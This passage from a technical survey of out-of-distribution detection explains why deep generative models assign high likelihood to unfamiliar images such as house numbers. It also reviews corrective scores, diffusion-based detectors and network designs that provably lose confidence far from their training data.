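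Dividing by length also removes the protection that ordinary feature distances give a ReLU network against inputs with enormous values. This loss could matter a great deal for hospital records with a misplaced decimal point.

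## Why do density models give high likelihood to unfamiliar data?

Density models often fail to give low likelihood to images far from their training data, although a simple one did catch the scaled hospital records that most classifiers missed. The failure on images is surprising because a density model has to assign a likelihood to the whole image, whereas a classifier can discard any detail that doesn't help to separate its classes. The density must also integrate to 1 over all possible images, so raising it around the training data means lowering it elsewhere.

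### House numbers rated above photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on several image collections. Glow is a normalising flow, a network that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size by reversible steps. Training pushes z towards a standard normal distribution, and the log-density of the image is

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

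The last term measures how much the network stretches the space around x. The table gives results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure therefore means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| House numbers | House numbers | 2.057 |
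| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

Images of house numbers are far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 model by the usual definition, yet the model gives them a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 test photographs. They need 1.075 fewer bits per dimension, which adds up to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 pixel values, or a density about 10^994 times higher. Images of a single colour have an even higher likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

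The same thing happened with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and with variational autoencoders. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. However, the failure does not occur in reverse, as a Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

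### High density where no samples fall

High density at a point doesn't mean that samples are likely to fall near it. For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the log-density is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

For a standard normal distribution in d = 1,000 dimensions, the squared length of a sample is the sum of 1,000 squared standard normal values. This sum has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45, so nearly all samples have a length close to 31.6. The density is highest at the origin, where it is about 10^217 times the density at a typical sample, a difference of about 500 nats (units of natural logarithm) in log density.

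Samples still almost never land near the origin, because that region has so little volume. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball of half the typical radius has 2^−1000 times the volume of the full ball. The density inside the smaller ball is at most e^500, or about 2^721, times the density at the typical radius, so a sample lands there with probability below 2^−279.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggests that image models behave similarly, and that images of house numbers lie in a region of high density from which the model almost never samples. It proposes accepting an input only if its log-density is close to the distribution's average. In the example, such a test might accept squared lengths between 910 and 1,090, which would reject the origin.

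### Simple images need few bits

The Gaussian example shows that this combination is possible but doesn't explain why house numbers in particular receive high density. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to house numbers lying "inside" the CIFAR-10 data, with roughly the same mean pixel values and a smaller variance. For a restricted version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, they derived an approximation that predicts higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the network's weights. They also found that moving an image's pixel values towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, which is consistent with this explanation.

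Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, instead attribute high likelihood to low visual complexity, which they estimate by the size of the image after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 across a range of datasets. In another experiment, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose at each step. But averaging also reduces the noise's variance, so this experiment can't show whether lower complexity or lower variance raised the likelihood.

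MNIST digits are a better test. They are mostly pure black with some white strokes, so their pixel values lie at the extremes rather than within the CIFAR-10 range. Yet a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to almost all of them than to its own training images, with an AUROC of 0.001. This result is due to the digits' low complexity rather than their variance.

One can state the role of complexity exactly. As *Resultant* (2024) describes, the average log-likelihood that a model p_θ gives to data from a distribution q has two parts:

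E_q[log p_θ(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p_θ)

The entropy H(q) is lower for more predictable data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how poorly the model matches the data and is never negative. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) attributes the high likelihood of unfamiliar data to the entropy term.

The Glow results give a rough estimate of both parts. House numbers take 2.057 bits under a model trained on them and 2.389 under the CIFAR-10 model, so the mismatch adds only about 0.33 bits. But when each dataset is scored by a model trained on it, house numbers take 1.41 bits fewer than CIFAR-10 photographs, a difference about four times as large as the mismatch. When a model trained on house numbers scores photographs, the photographs are both more complex and a poor match for the model, so they correctly get lower likelihood.

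### Neighbouring pixels predict one another

Why is the penalty for mismatch so small? Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the answer in the layers of flows such as Glow. Each of these coupling layers leaves part of the image unchanged and uses it to transform the rest:

y = (x + t) · exp(s)

A small network computes t and s from the unchanged part. The sum of the s values is added to the log-likelihood, so large s values raise it directly. But they also magnify y, and large outputs have low density under the normal distribution. The likelihood is therefore highest when −t predicts x closely, because the remainder x + t is then small enough to magnify without making y large.

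If the prediction is wrong by 0.01, multiplying the error by 100 adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats to the log-likelihood, and the resulting value of 1 subtracts only 0.5. If the prediction is wrong by 0.1, the same multiplication gives 10, which subtracts 50. Likelihood therefore depends heavily on how well the network predicts pixels, and in many layers it can predict each pixel from its immediate neighbours. This works better on house numbers than on photographs of horses, because house numbers have larger areas of even colour.

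Kirichenko and colleagues tried to prevent this by making each layer predict one half of the image from the other. But one layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to reconstruct the top half, even when a flow trained on clothing was given digits. Forcing the small networks to compress their information worked better. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST then assigned higher likelihood to clothing than to digits, but one trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, still assigned slightly higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces.

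These flows can separate the datasets if training explicitly lowers the likelihood of the OOD images, so they don't lack capacity. Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that for any bounded density and finite training set, there is another density with the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of other images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, and the architecture influences which one the network learns. PixelCNN and diffusion models have no coupling layers but fail in the same way, so coupling layers can't be the whole cause. All of these models may well share a tendency to predict pixels from nearby ones.

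### The same image in different coordinates

According to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, even a perfect model would offer no guarantee, because density depends on how one represents the data. If a reversible function f changes the representation, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|

Suppose pixel brightness b is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so every brightness has a density of 1. If a camera stores b² instead, the density at a stored value y is 1/(2√y). A pixel with b = 0.1 now has a density of 5, and one with b = 0.9 has a density of 0.56. The darker pixel now has nine times the likelihood of the brighter one, although the scene and the information in the file are the same.

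Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. If the new coordinates make the density uniform, neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can reject any input. Another change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Le Lan and Dinh's theorem rules out a general guarantee that density can detect anomalies, but it doesn't explain why simple images in particular receive high likelihood when models use ordinary pixel values. The theorem would be equally consistent with the opposite pattern. In practice, using density to detect anomalies means assuming that the chosen representation suits the task.

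Changing the representation can indeed help a great deal. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features from an ImageNet classifier instead of on pixels. The flows trained on faces and on house numbers then had AUROCs close to 1. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 0.73 on house numbers, but at least the ranking was no longer reversed. (This change of representation is not reversible, since the classifier discards information, so it goes beyond what Le Lan and Dinh's theorem covers.)

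### Thin regions with high density

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can give images high density yet never generate them. The explanation uses local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways an image can change and still resemble the data the model has learned. Simple images can change in fewer ways, so they lie in thinner regions, which can contain very little probability even when their density is high.

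A three-dimensional model could put almost all its probability into a flat disc and one millionth into a distant needle. Suppose the disc has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 10^−9 in the third, while the needle has 1 in one direction and 10^−9 in the other two. The density at the centre of the needle is then about 1,000 times that at the centre of the disc, because the needle has about a millionth of the disc's probability in a billionth of its volume. Even so, only one sample in a million comes from the needle.

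*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues instead that the models fit the data poorly, and that a good likelihood on held-out data can't prove otherwise because nobody knows the entropy of real images. But Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST also gives digits higher likelihood than its own generated images. A model fits its own samples perfectly by definition, so poor fit can't explain this result. It may still explain, though, why the model has a narrow region of high density around digits at all.

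These explanations are mostly compatible. Low entropy and low dimension both describe simple images, and prediction from neighbouring pixels explains why a model transfers so well to unfamiliar images. Images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in meaning but have similar pixel statistics, and likelihood depends mainly on pixel statistics. Random noise is far from CIFAR-10 in both respects, and the CIFAR-10 models detect it perfectly. *Resultant* still calls the fundamental reasons for the failure unresolved.

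### What the corrections fix and what they break

Several corrections compare the likelihood with a second quantity. Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the number of bits the model needs:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher S means an input looks more OOD. If a photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 after compression, its S is −1.0. A house number that takes 2.4 bits under the model and 2.9 after compression has an S of −0.5, so it looks more OOD than the photograph despite its higher likelihood. With Glow, this correction raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950.

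Likelihood-ratio methods divide a model's density by that of a background model. In 2019, Jie Ren and colleagues proposed training the background model on randomly altered images. Dividing should cancel whatever the two models have in common, such as the likelihood of an image's plain black background. The ratio also stays the same when the coordinates change, because the change scales both densities by the same factor. But Le Lan and Dinh note that choosing a background model means guessing what anomalies will look like.

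Kamkari and colleagues propose a detector that accepts an image only if its likelihood and its local dimension are both above their thresholds. They compared the methods using the same flows, and the table gives the AUROC for each.

| Trained on → tested on | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 0.073 | 0.666 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
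| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.063 | 0.299 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 → faces | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.302 | 0.771 | 0.987 |
| House numbers → faces | 0.996 | 0.099 | 0.639 | 0.996 |

The complexity correction and the likelihood ratio both do worse than plain likelihood when the OOD images are more complex than the training data. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports a similar drop for a variational autoencoder trained on Fashion-MNIST. Plain likelihood separated random noise from Fashion-MNIST images perfectly, but the complexity correction reduced the AUROC to 0.490. Noise compresses badly, so subtracting its compressed size removes much of the evidence that it is OOD.

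The two-threshold method seems to avoid this, but the way Kamkari and colleagues calculate AUROC favours it. For each false-alarm rate, they use the best pair of thresholds, which can only be found with OOD data. With the dimension threshold set to zero, the method is the same as likelihood alone, so by this measure it can never do worse than likelihood, though it could if both thresholds had to be fixed in advance. Even with this advantage, its AUROC on faces is only 0.655.

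A typicality test misses any anomaly whose log-density is ordinary. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the vector (31.6, 0, 0, …, 0) has a typical squared length, although its first value is 31.6 standard deviations from the mean. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier proof that such blind spots are unavoidable for a single score. Unless the score practically determines the input, other distributions exist that produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the ordinary data. In this example, moving each ordinary sample's entire length into its first coordinate creates such a distribution. Any test based on log-density alone then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for separating the altered samples from ordinary ones.

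### Diffusion models

Most recent density-based detectors use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Training mixes a clean image x with random noise ε to give x_t = αx + βε, and a network D learns to predict x from x_t. One can calculate a likelihood from such a model, but it is also high for unfamiliar data. Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.064 for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers.

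Many detectors therefore use the reconstruction error, ‖x − D(x_t)‖², on the assumption that the network restores familiar images better. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves that, for a denoiser ideal for ID data, the average error on OOD data minus that on ID data is the sum of two terms. The first is the penalty for using this denoiser on OOD data, which is never negative. The second is how much harder OOD data is to denoise than ID data when each has its own ideal denoiser. If OOD data is so much easier to denoise that the second term outweighs the penalty, OOD data gets the lower average error. Differences in denoising difficulty can therefore mislead these detectors in the same way that differences in entropy mislead detectors based on likelihood.

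For example, suppose ID points lie at a height of either +1 or −1, while OOD points lie at 0. Heavy noise hides which height an ID point came from, so the denoiser predicts about 0. The squared error is then about 1 for ID points and 0 for OOD points. With little noise, the denoiser predicts the nearer height, so OOD points correctly get the larger error.

The denoiser's sensitivity contains information that its error lacks. At a height of 0, a slight change in the noisy input can move the prediction from one level towards the other. *EigenScore* (2025) measures the corresponding spread of clean images that could have produced the noisy input. *SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) combines the size of the log-density's gradient with a measure of the log-density's curvature, then checks how common the result is among ID images, much like a typicality test. Javid and colleagues combine reconstruction error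 with the sensitivity of a layer inside the network. The table gives some of their AUROC results. DiffPath uses the path an image follows as the model turns it into noise.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 → house numbers | CIFAR-100 → faces | House numbers → faces | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.484 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.464 | 0.994 | 0.701 |
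| Reconstruction (DDPM-OOD) | 0.944 | 0.496 | 0.996 | 0.817 |
| DiffPath | 0.729 | 0.887 | 0.328 | 0.784 |
| SCOPED | 0.658 | 0.821 | 0.932 | 0.756 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.427 | 0.994 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.544 | 0.996 | 0.897 |

The newer detectors are much better on average than likelihood, but none is reliable on every pair of training and test datasets. DiffPath is the best at detecting faces when the training data is CIFAR-100, but when the training data is house numbers, it tends to rate the same faces as more familiar than the house numbers. The low scores for telling faces from CIFAR-100 images may partly reflect the test itself, since CIFAR-100 has classes for men and women.

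Baselines also vary so much between studies that figures should be compared across them with caution. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, likelihood has an AUROC of 0.545 here but below 0.1 in the studies by Serrà and Kamkari. The complexity correction reached 0.950 in Serrà and colleagues' own test, 0.835 in Kamkari's and 0.540 in Javid's.

DUO takes 197 network evaluations and 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, while EigenScore takes 7,000 evaluations and 9.48 seconds. DUO also needs a diffusion model trained on the ID data. *Geometry over Density* (2026) reports that detectors built for one domain typically require 50,000 to 200,000 training images. It also warns that the density gradients a diffusion model learns are unreliable on OOD inputs, because training never covers them.

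Another option is to model the density of features instead of pixels. *Tippett-minimum Fusion* (2026) trains diffusion models on the features of several pretrained networks, on the premise that density is better behaved there. These features reflect meaning better than pixels do, but very different images can still have overlapping features, as happened with the distance-based detectors.

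## Can a single model be built to lose confidence far from its training data?

A ReLU network's architecture makes its confidence grow along almost every ray, so a different architecture can prevent this. In several constructions, confidence provably falls, or at least stops short of certainty, as an input moves away from the training data. Most of these proofs concern inputs with extreme values, so they have little bearing on unfamiliar photographs.

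### Radial-basis networks

A radial-basis network stores the training examples x_l and computes each logit from the input's distance to them:

ℓ_k(x) = Σ_l c_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Training sets the coefficients c_kl, and γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from every example, all the exponentials are close to zero, so the logits are too, and softmax gives every class about the same probability.

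Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example, K the number of classes, and B the largest value of Σ_l |c_jl − c_kl| for any two classes j and k. Two logits can then differ by at most B exp(−γr²), and every class probability lies within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(B / log(1 + Kε))

With γ = 1, B = 10, K = 10 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is log(10/0.0953) ≈ 4.65, so r must be at least about 2.2. Beyond that distance, confidence is at most 11%. Larger coefficients make little difference to this distance, which rises only to 3.4 when B is 10,000.

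However, the network also loses confidence on new ID inputs beyond this distance. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image range from 0 to 1, brightening each by 0.05 moves the image by 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8, so a slightly brighter copy of a training image could be too far away. A smaller γ would extend the distance, but pixel distance would remain a poor guide to content. Hein and colleagues considered proving a similar result for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem.

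### Training on noise images

Hein and colleagues also tried to lower confidence through training alone. Their simpler method, CEDA, adds noise images to the training data and penalises confidence on them. ACET goes further by searching around each noise image n for the image u with the highest confidence. It minimises

(1/N) Σ_i L(x_i, y_i) + λ E_n[max_u log p_max(u)]

where L is the usual classification loss, p_max is the network's confidence, and each pixel of u may differ from n by at most 0.3. CEDA omits the search and uses n itself. In the experiments, half the images in each training batch were noise. The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

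| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Both methods lower confidence on noise to chance level without increasing the error on CIFAR-10, but only ACET also keeps confidence low on images close to the noise. Confidence also falls on images of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-100, whose photographs of objects are much more similar to the training data.

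ACET can't guarantee low confidence far from the training data, because the trained model is still a ReLU network. Hein and colleagues tested how much noise images had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence. ACET raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

Even close to the noise images, ACET lowers only the highest confidence that its search finds. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) trained an ACET network on CIFAR-10 with photographs in place of noise. It separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.993. A stronger search, which changed each pixel of the house numbers by at most 0.01, reduced this to 0.046.

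### A Bayesian last layer

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved that for two classes, averaging predictions over plausible weights in the last layer alone is enough to keep confidence below a limit.

With two classes, the gap between the logits is wᵀz, where z is the feature vector. Suppose w has a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The gap then has mean m = μᵀz and variance v = zᵀΣz, and the averaged confidence is approximately

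σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to the scale factor α. The mean m therefore grows in proportion to α, and so does the standard deviation √v. Their ratio approaches a constant, and confidence levels off at a value no higher than

σ(‖μ‖ / √(πs/8))

where s is the smallest variance of w in any direction.

The table uses the earlier example of a gap that grows as 0.2α and gives the gap a standard deviation of 0.1α. The last column adds a variance of 0.001α³.

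| α | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | With added cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| 50 | 99.995% | 95% | 78% |
| 1,000 | over 99.999% | 96% | 58% |
| 100,000 | over 99.999% | 96% | 51% |

The Bayesian last layer's confidence levels off at 96%, far above the 50% of an even guess. With a standard deviation of 0.5α, it would level off at 65%. The theorem's limit can also be too high to be useful. If ‖μ‖ = 5 and s = 0.01, the limit differs from 100% by less than one part in 10^34.

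Kristiadi and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centered on the trained weights, with its covariance derived from the curvature of the loss around them. The network needs no retraining. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 without the approximation and 151 for the slowest method that applies it to every layer.

The method also lowers confidence on familiar data. In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, it reduced mean confidence on noise images multiplied by 100 from 99% to 51%, and raised AUROC from 0.11 to 0.995. But mean confidence on the ordinary test images dropped from 96% to 76%.

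The theorem covers only two classes. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude from experiments that the method also works with more, but one of their results contradicts this. With all ten MNIST digits, the network with a Bayesian last layer was still 99.9% confident about noise multiplied by 2,000, and its AUROC was 0.10. Treating every layer as Bayesian raised the AUROC to as much as 0.97.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig explain why confidence levels off too high. A network has finitely many ReLU units, so beyond some distance no new ones switch on, and the variance grows only as α². Their remedy is to add the variance that infinitely many further units max(0, x − c) would contribute, switching on one after another as the input moves outwards. If the weights of these units are independent with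 mean zero, the added variance at distance x is proportional to

∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

The standard deviation then grows as α^1.5, faster than the mean, and the probability of each of K classes tends to 1/K. The proof holds for any number of classes, but it relies on an approximation like the one above. Convergence can be slow, as in the table's last column, where confidence is still 58% at α = 1,000.

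The added variance is designed to be negligible near the training data, so the basic version hardly affects ordinary OOD images. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also added variance based on the hidden layers and tuned its size with noise images. Average FPR95 over five OOD datasets fell from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST, but only from 69.5% to 63.0% for CIFAR-100. The tuning made confidence on ID data slightly less accurate. They explain that a single scale factor per layer cannot raise the variance of an outlier while keeping it low for nearby training data.

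### An extra class that outgrows the others

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class for OOD inputs. Its logit depends on the squares of the features:

ℓ_(K+1) = Σ_j w_j z_j² + b, with every w_j > 0

Suppose a model has one feature z, an ordinary class with the logit 2z, and an extra class with the logit 0.1z² − 5. At z = 3, the logits are 6 and −4.1, so the model favors the ordinary class by a wide margin. At z = 30, they are 60 and 85, so it favors the extra class.

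Rashid and colleagues prove that confidence in an original class never tends to 1 as the input moves outward along a ray, whatever network computes the features. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction. An extra class with an ordinary linear logit has no such guarantee, because the logit of an original class may have a steeper slope.

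They tested this with noise images multiplied by 10,000. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ordinary networks accepted at least 99% of the noise on each of five training datasets, while networks with the squared extra class accepted none. Networks with the linear extra class gave inconsistent results. On CIFAR-10, they accepted an average of 20% of the noise over five runs, with an error margin consistent with one run accepting everything and four accepting nothing.

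The proof that the extra class wins depends on the features growing. The sum of squares is smallest when all the features are zero, so it does not help with unfamiliar images that produce short feature vectors. The network has to learn to recognise these from examples. Rashid and colleagues trained it on 300,000 assorted images as samples of OOD data, and its performance on realistic images depends on how well such samples represent the images it will encounter.

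### Certified low confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine a classifier with two density models. One density, p_in, describes the ID images, and the other, p_out, describes a broad collection of other images. If q_y is the classifier's probability for class y, the combined model's probability is

p_y = (q_y p_in + p_out/K) / (p_in + p_out)

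This is a weighted average of the classifier's prediction and a guess that gives every class equal probability. Where p_in is a hundredth of p_out, confidence in a ten-class problem is at most 10.9%, even if the classifier assigns 100% to one class.

Flows and similar density models can assign high density to unfamiliar images, so Meinke and Hein model p_in and p_out each as a mixture of 100 Gaussians. They make every Gaussian in p_out wider than every Gaussian in p_in. The narrower Gaussians decay faster, so p_in/p_out tends to zero in every direction. Their theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which confidence is at most (1 + ε)/K.

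To see where confidence drops, suppose each density is a single Gaussian around the same centre, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 in 3,072 dimensions. At distance d from the centre,

log(p_in/p_out) = 3,072 log 2 − 0.375d²

This is zero at d ≈ 75, while typical ID samples lie at about 55. Within a few units around 75, confidence falls from the classifier's own value to an even guess across classes. Any OOD image closer to the centre keeps the classifier's own confidence.

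Meinke and Hein can also bound confidence over a whole region. Unlike a limit along a ray, this guarantee covers images with valid pixel values. Around each of 200 noise images, they computed the largest region in which their model's confidence is certain to stay at or below 11% for ten classes. They then searched these regions for images that would fool other detectors. In every region, they found an image that a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure classified more confidently than the median CIFAR-10 test image. The Mahalanobis detector also failed in every region.

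But the certificate adds little on ordinary OOD images. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 0.942 with the certified method, 0.953 with outlier exposure and 0.873 with ordinary training, so most of the improvement comes from training on other images. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that the certified method has no advantage over outlier exposure unless the inputs are very far from the training data, which they attribute to the limited power of Gaussian mixtures.

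Their own method replaces the densities with a small second network that estimates the probability that an input is ID. For each layer, they calculate the range of values its units can take if every pixel changes by up to 0.01. If the ID probability cannot exceed p under such changes, the combined model's confidence cannot exceed

1/K + p(K − 1)/K

which is 28% for p = 0.2 and ten classes. They also force all the weights in the second network's last layer to be negative. Its ReLU units never output negative values, so as their outputs grow, the ID probability falls to zero and confidence tends to 1/K.

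This model kept 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and had an AUROC of 0.983 on house numbers. But its guaranteed AUROC is only 0.533 when each pixel can change by up to 0.01, which is barely better than guessing. Meinke and colleagues say that no current method, including theirs, gives a useful guarantee for the error rate at a 95% threshold.

An earlier method applies such bounds directly to the classifier. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports almost no loss of accuracy, even on CIFAR-10. But when Meinke and colleagues retrained that model, its accuracy was about 87%, compared with 95% for an ordinary network.

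### Networks that preserve distance

Feature distance would be more reliable if the network could not map inputs far from the training data to features close to those of the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and Padhy, 2020) introduced SNGP, which aims to prevent this in a single network. SNGP replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty increases with distance from the training examples. This distance is measured between features, as *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains, so SNGP also limits the weights of the hidden layers to preserve distances between inputs.

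The limit works for residual layers, which add a correction to their input: h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose small enough weights ensure that g changes by at most c times as much as x, with c below 1. Then

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

so no layer can make a distance vanish. In principle, this counters the loss of domain information in single-domain training.

But the guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten layers could still shrink one distance a thousandfold and stretch another by a factor of 58. The guarantee also can't hold for a whole network that has fewer features than inputs, because any continuous function from, for example, 3,072 pixel values to 512 features must give some different images identical features. At best, such a network preserves the distances that matter among realistic images. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) encourages the same property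 by adding a term to the loss, and it aims to preserve meaningful distances only approximately.

In tests on images and text, SNGP was competitive with ensembles of networks at detecting OOD data and did better than other single-network methods. This is evidence that the design works in practice, but it doesn't prove that distant inputs keep distant features.

Some recent work instead seeks a bound on the prediction error that grows with distance. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) starts from the assumption that the true function and the model each change by at most L per unit of distance. If the model's error at the nearest training point is e, its error at distance d from that point is then at most

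e + 2Ld

With L = 1 and e = 0.1, the bound is 6.1 at a distance of 3. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) considers the largest possible error over all admissible functions that fit the data within a given tolerance. Such bounds suit predicting numbers better than classification, because a class label jumps at a boundary and no finite L allows a jump. They also require a value of L for an unknown function.

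*Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) tries to restore such guarantees for spline networks with many inputs. Checking at every point that uncertainty grows with distance is impractical, so the paper measures the share of sampled directions in which uncertainty rises away from the nearest training point. A high share is useful evidence, but uncertainty could still fall in directions outside the sample.

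### Performance near the training data

Methods that provably work far from the training data are often not the best close to it. The table shows the percentage of OOD images that networks trained on CIFAR-100 accepted in tests by Rashid and colleagues, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. The feature density is a Gaussian mixture fitted to an ordinary network's features.

| Detector | Noise × 10,000 | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
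|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100 | 71.0 | 79.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 60.2 | 80.7 |
| Feature density | 0 | 82.4 | 92.8 |
| Linear extra class | 20 | 21.9 | 79.4 |
| Squared extra class | 0 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Squared extra class, added by fine-tuning | 0 | 46.1 | 88.9 |

The feature density rejects all the scaled noise but accepts more house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs than the ordinary network does. The squared extra class doesn't have this problem with house numbers, probably because it was trained on sample OOD images, as the linear version does almost as well. No method improves on the ordinary network for CIFAR-10 photographs, which are near-OOD here.

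Kristiadi and colleagues found a similar reversal when they put a Gaussian process on top of a network without preserving distances. For CIFAR-100, this raised AUROC from the ordinary network's 0.03 to 0.90 on noise multiplied by 2,000, but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.63 on house numbers.

This pattern has exceptions. When the training data was Fashion-MNIST, the feature density accepted 0.6% of MNIST digits, while the squared extra class accepted 6.7% and the ordinary network 74.8%. When the training data was CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process improved AUROC on house numbers from 0.96 to 0.99. None of the theorems implies that a guarantee far from the training data must make detection worse near it.

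A likely reason for the pattern is that a proof about all distant inputs needs a component simple enough to analyse at any distance, such as a Gaussian or a squared feature. Such a component may not capture the finer differences needed to tell a familiar object from a similar unfamiliar one.

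## What is gained by combining several scores from one network?

With two scores, one can detect OOD inputs far from the training data while the other detects those close to it. The simplest way to combine two detectors is to flag an input whenever either one flags it. An OOD input then gets through only if both detectors miss it.

Suppose one detector misses 40% of OOD inputs and another misses 10%. If the misses are independent, the combination misses 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. If the first detector misses everything the second one misses, the combination still misses 10%. The benefit therefore depends on how much the misses overlap as well as on how good each detector is.

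False alarms add up too. If each threshold rejects 5% of ID data, the two together reject up to 10%, or 9.75% if the rejections are independent. To keep the total at 5%, each may reject only about 2.5%, so each detector misses more OOD inputs. If the scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for ID and OOD data, the miss rates rise from 40% and 10% to 52% and 17%. If the misses are independent, the combination now misses 8.8%, hardly better than the 10% the second detector misses alone at its original threshold. If the first detector also misses every input the second one misses, the combination misses 17%, which is worse than using the second detector alone.

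Most published methods add scores instead. They first standardise each score by subtracting its mean on ID data and dividing by its standard deviation. If the two scores in the example are independent, their sum misses only 3.9% of OOD inputs while rejecting 5% of ID data. Adding works well for inputs that are mildly unusual on both scores. An input 1.5 standard deviations below the ID mean on each would pass both separate thresholds, but its sum of −3 is below the sum's threshold of −2.3. However, an input at −3 on one score and +1 on the other has a sum of −2 and is accepted, although the first detector alone would flag it.

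### ViM: adding what the logits leave out

Features can change in directions to which the logits don't respond. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the logits with a measure that can pick up such changes:

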